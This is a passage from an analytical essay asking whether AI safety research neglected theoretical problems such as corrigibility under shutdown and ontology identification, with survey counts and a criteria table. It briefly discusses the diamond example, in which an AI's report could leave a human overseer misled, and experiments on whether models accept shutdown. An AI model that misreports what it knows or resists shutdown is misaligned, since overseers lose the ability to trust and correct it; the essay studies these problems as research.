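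Later work on eliciting latent knowledge takes up part of the problem. The Alignment Research Center, another non-profit in Berkeley, described the task in 2021 with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the system may have detected that the diamond is gone, while a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong. The task is to train the system to report what it knows, not what the person would believe, which requires it to translate from its own model of the world into human terms.

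The two problems still differ, because extracting what a model knows today does not settle what an old goal should mean after the model learns something new. Arb Research, a consultancy that surveys the field, lists the extraction of latent knowledge under interpretability and two theoretical programmes under ontology identification. In one, John Wentworth and others study whether different minds tend to form the same concepts. Vanessa Kosoy leads the other, which aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that includes a translation between an AI system's ontology and ours. Arb Research also notes that one approach to guaranteeing the safety of AI systems requires a solution to the ontology problem but not to the latent knowledge problem.

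MIRI's agenda placed ontology identification under value specification. That heading is still in use, but it now covers different work. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gives three examples of work on specifying values: training a model on people's judgements of its answers, inferring goals from behaviour, and training a model to follow written principles. None of these by itself determines what the goals refer to when the model's concepts change. Someone searching for papers on "value specification" would find many and could fail to notice that this question had been dropped.

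In its original form, the question is about an agent with an explicit goal, written in terms of an explicit model of the world. Language models are not built like that, but developers do give them written principles that use words such as "harm", and a model's grasp of those words depends on its training. A researcher could train a detector that finds the concept of harm in a model's internal activity, train the model further on new subjects, and check whether the detector still picks out the same cases. If it often failed, the old question would have a clear counterpart in trained models. If concepts stayed stable under every kind of training that developers use, the question would matter much less in practice.

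### How much theory is left

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022), an early map of the field, used a program to sort articles into five clusters. The largest, with 988 articles, was alignment foundations, where the field had started.

By contrast, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the latest of Arb Research's annual surveys, has 772 entries under its research topics, not counting a separate list arranged by company.

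| Topic in the 2025 survey | Works listed |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 202 |
| Extracting latent knowledge (part of interpretability) | 9 |
| Tests of what models can and will do | 183 |
| Deliberate attacks on models (part of tests) | 57 |
| Theory | 65 |
| Agent foundations (part of theory) | 10 |
| Corrigibility, including shutdown (part of theory) | 19 |
| Ontology identification (part of theory) | 16 |

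Theory makes up about 8 per cent of the total. The compilers call their survey shallow because they spent only about two hours on each topic. A commenter found that a language model seemed to have invented the titles of the three works listed for his organization. An error of that size would hardly change the totals, but it is a reason not to rely on individual entries.

The 65 works on theory can't be reliably compared with the 988 articles in the 2022 count, because the two sources count different things. Kirchner's group counted every article that the program put in the cluster, whereas the survey lists selected works for one year, under narrower headings. If the 988 articles had appeared evenly over ten years, there would have been about 99 a year, which suggests a fall of a third, but the difference in method could account for all of it.

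Counting only arXiv papers would also make theory look rarer than it was. Kirchner and colleagues found that theory tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for the field, and applied work on arXiv. *Unintentional AI safety research* reports that about half the researchers in another 2022 study said the forum was their main place for sharing research.

There is even less data on the number of researchers. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, someone familiar with one small agent-foundations group estimated that it had about two full-time researchers that year. The 2025 survey estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting the behaviour of existing models, mostly at AI companies. These figures show how small one theoretical group is, but not whether there are fewer theorists than in 2016.

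The older problems still attract interest. The survey's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, links 6 research agendas to the difficulty of building agents that accept correction, and 24 to the difficulty of specifying values. Some funders also support theory. The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute opened in 2025, includes learning theory in its research agenda. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* is about how training shapes the way a model generalizes, because a model can do well in training and still act unsafely elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramar had asked much the same question about shutdown. Unlike MIRI's theorists, who mostly studied agents with no training process, the institute wants theory about how real models learn.

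### Neglect or good judgement?

On this evidence, neither problem meets all six criteria.

| Criterion | Shutdown problem | Ontology identification |
|---|---|---|
| Well posed or partly answered | Yes | Yes, for simple models |
| Attention fell in absolute terms | Unknown | Unknown |
| Language-model research cannot state it or sets it aside | Mostly no | Partly |
| Presuppositions hold for trained models | Disputed | Largely untested |
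| Not relocated | No, partly in philosophy and model testing | Partly relocated to interpretability |
| Change of approach was the cause | Not shown | Not shown |

The shutdown problem is a poor candidate for a Kuhn loss, since theorists and experimenters are both working on it. Ontology identification is a better candidate, because work on latent knowledge covers only part of it and few people seem to be asking what should happen to a goal when a model's concepts change.

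Those who think the field has neglected theory can point to the limits of testing. A shutdown test shows what current models do in situations that experimenters can set up. Predicting whether a much more capable system, or one that could modify itself, would behave the same way requires some account of why the behaviour occurs. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* defends agent foundations as the work of founding a field, and complains that others tend to dismiss it as "armchair philosophy". The history of neural networks gives this view some support. Most AI researchers had stopped asking what larger networks could do long before anyone had a practical way to train them, and the lack of early results turned out to be a bad guide to the networks' potential.

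The opposing view is that theorists in 2014 had to guess what advanced AI systems would be like, and guessed partly wrong. They studied agents with explicit goals, but the systems that arrived had learned from human writing and could discuss instructions in ordinary language. Experiments on these systems produced results that developers could use within months. Researchers who switched to studying them were like the astronomers who turned to real planetary systems once they could detect any. Someone who holds this view can accept that the old questions were sound and still think another year of proofs would have been a worse use of scarce researchers.

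Experimentalists are more convincing about shutdown, and theorists about changing ontologies. Researchers have learned things about shutdown from experiments that they could not have learned from the theorems, such as how much depends on the wording of a request. There are no comparable experiments on changing ontologies, so it is too early to say that theorists were wrong to worry about them.

The reasons for the decline are also unclear. MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and gave this as a reason for turning to policymakers and the public. That is closer to the theorists failing by their own standards than to their losing to a rival approach. Funding also mattered, at least afterwards, since Demski was still looking for it in August 2024. Many of the people who now experiment on language models entered the field after such models existed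 and had never worked on agent foundations, so they did not abandon it.

The missing evidence would not be hard to collect. Researchers could count the papers that try to answer each question in each year since 2014, on the Alignment Forum as well as in journals and on arXiv, and interview people who left theoretical work. The field is small enough for people to do most of the reading themselves. At ten minutes an article, one person could go through the 988 articles in the 2022 cluster in about four working weeks.
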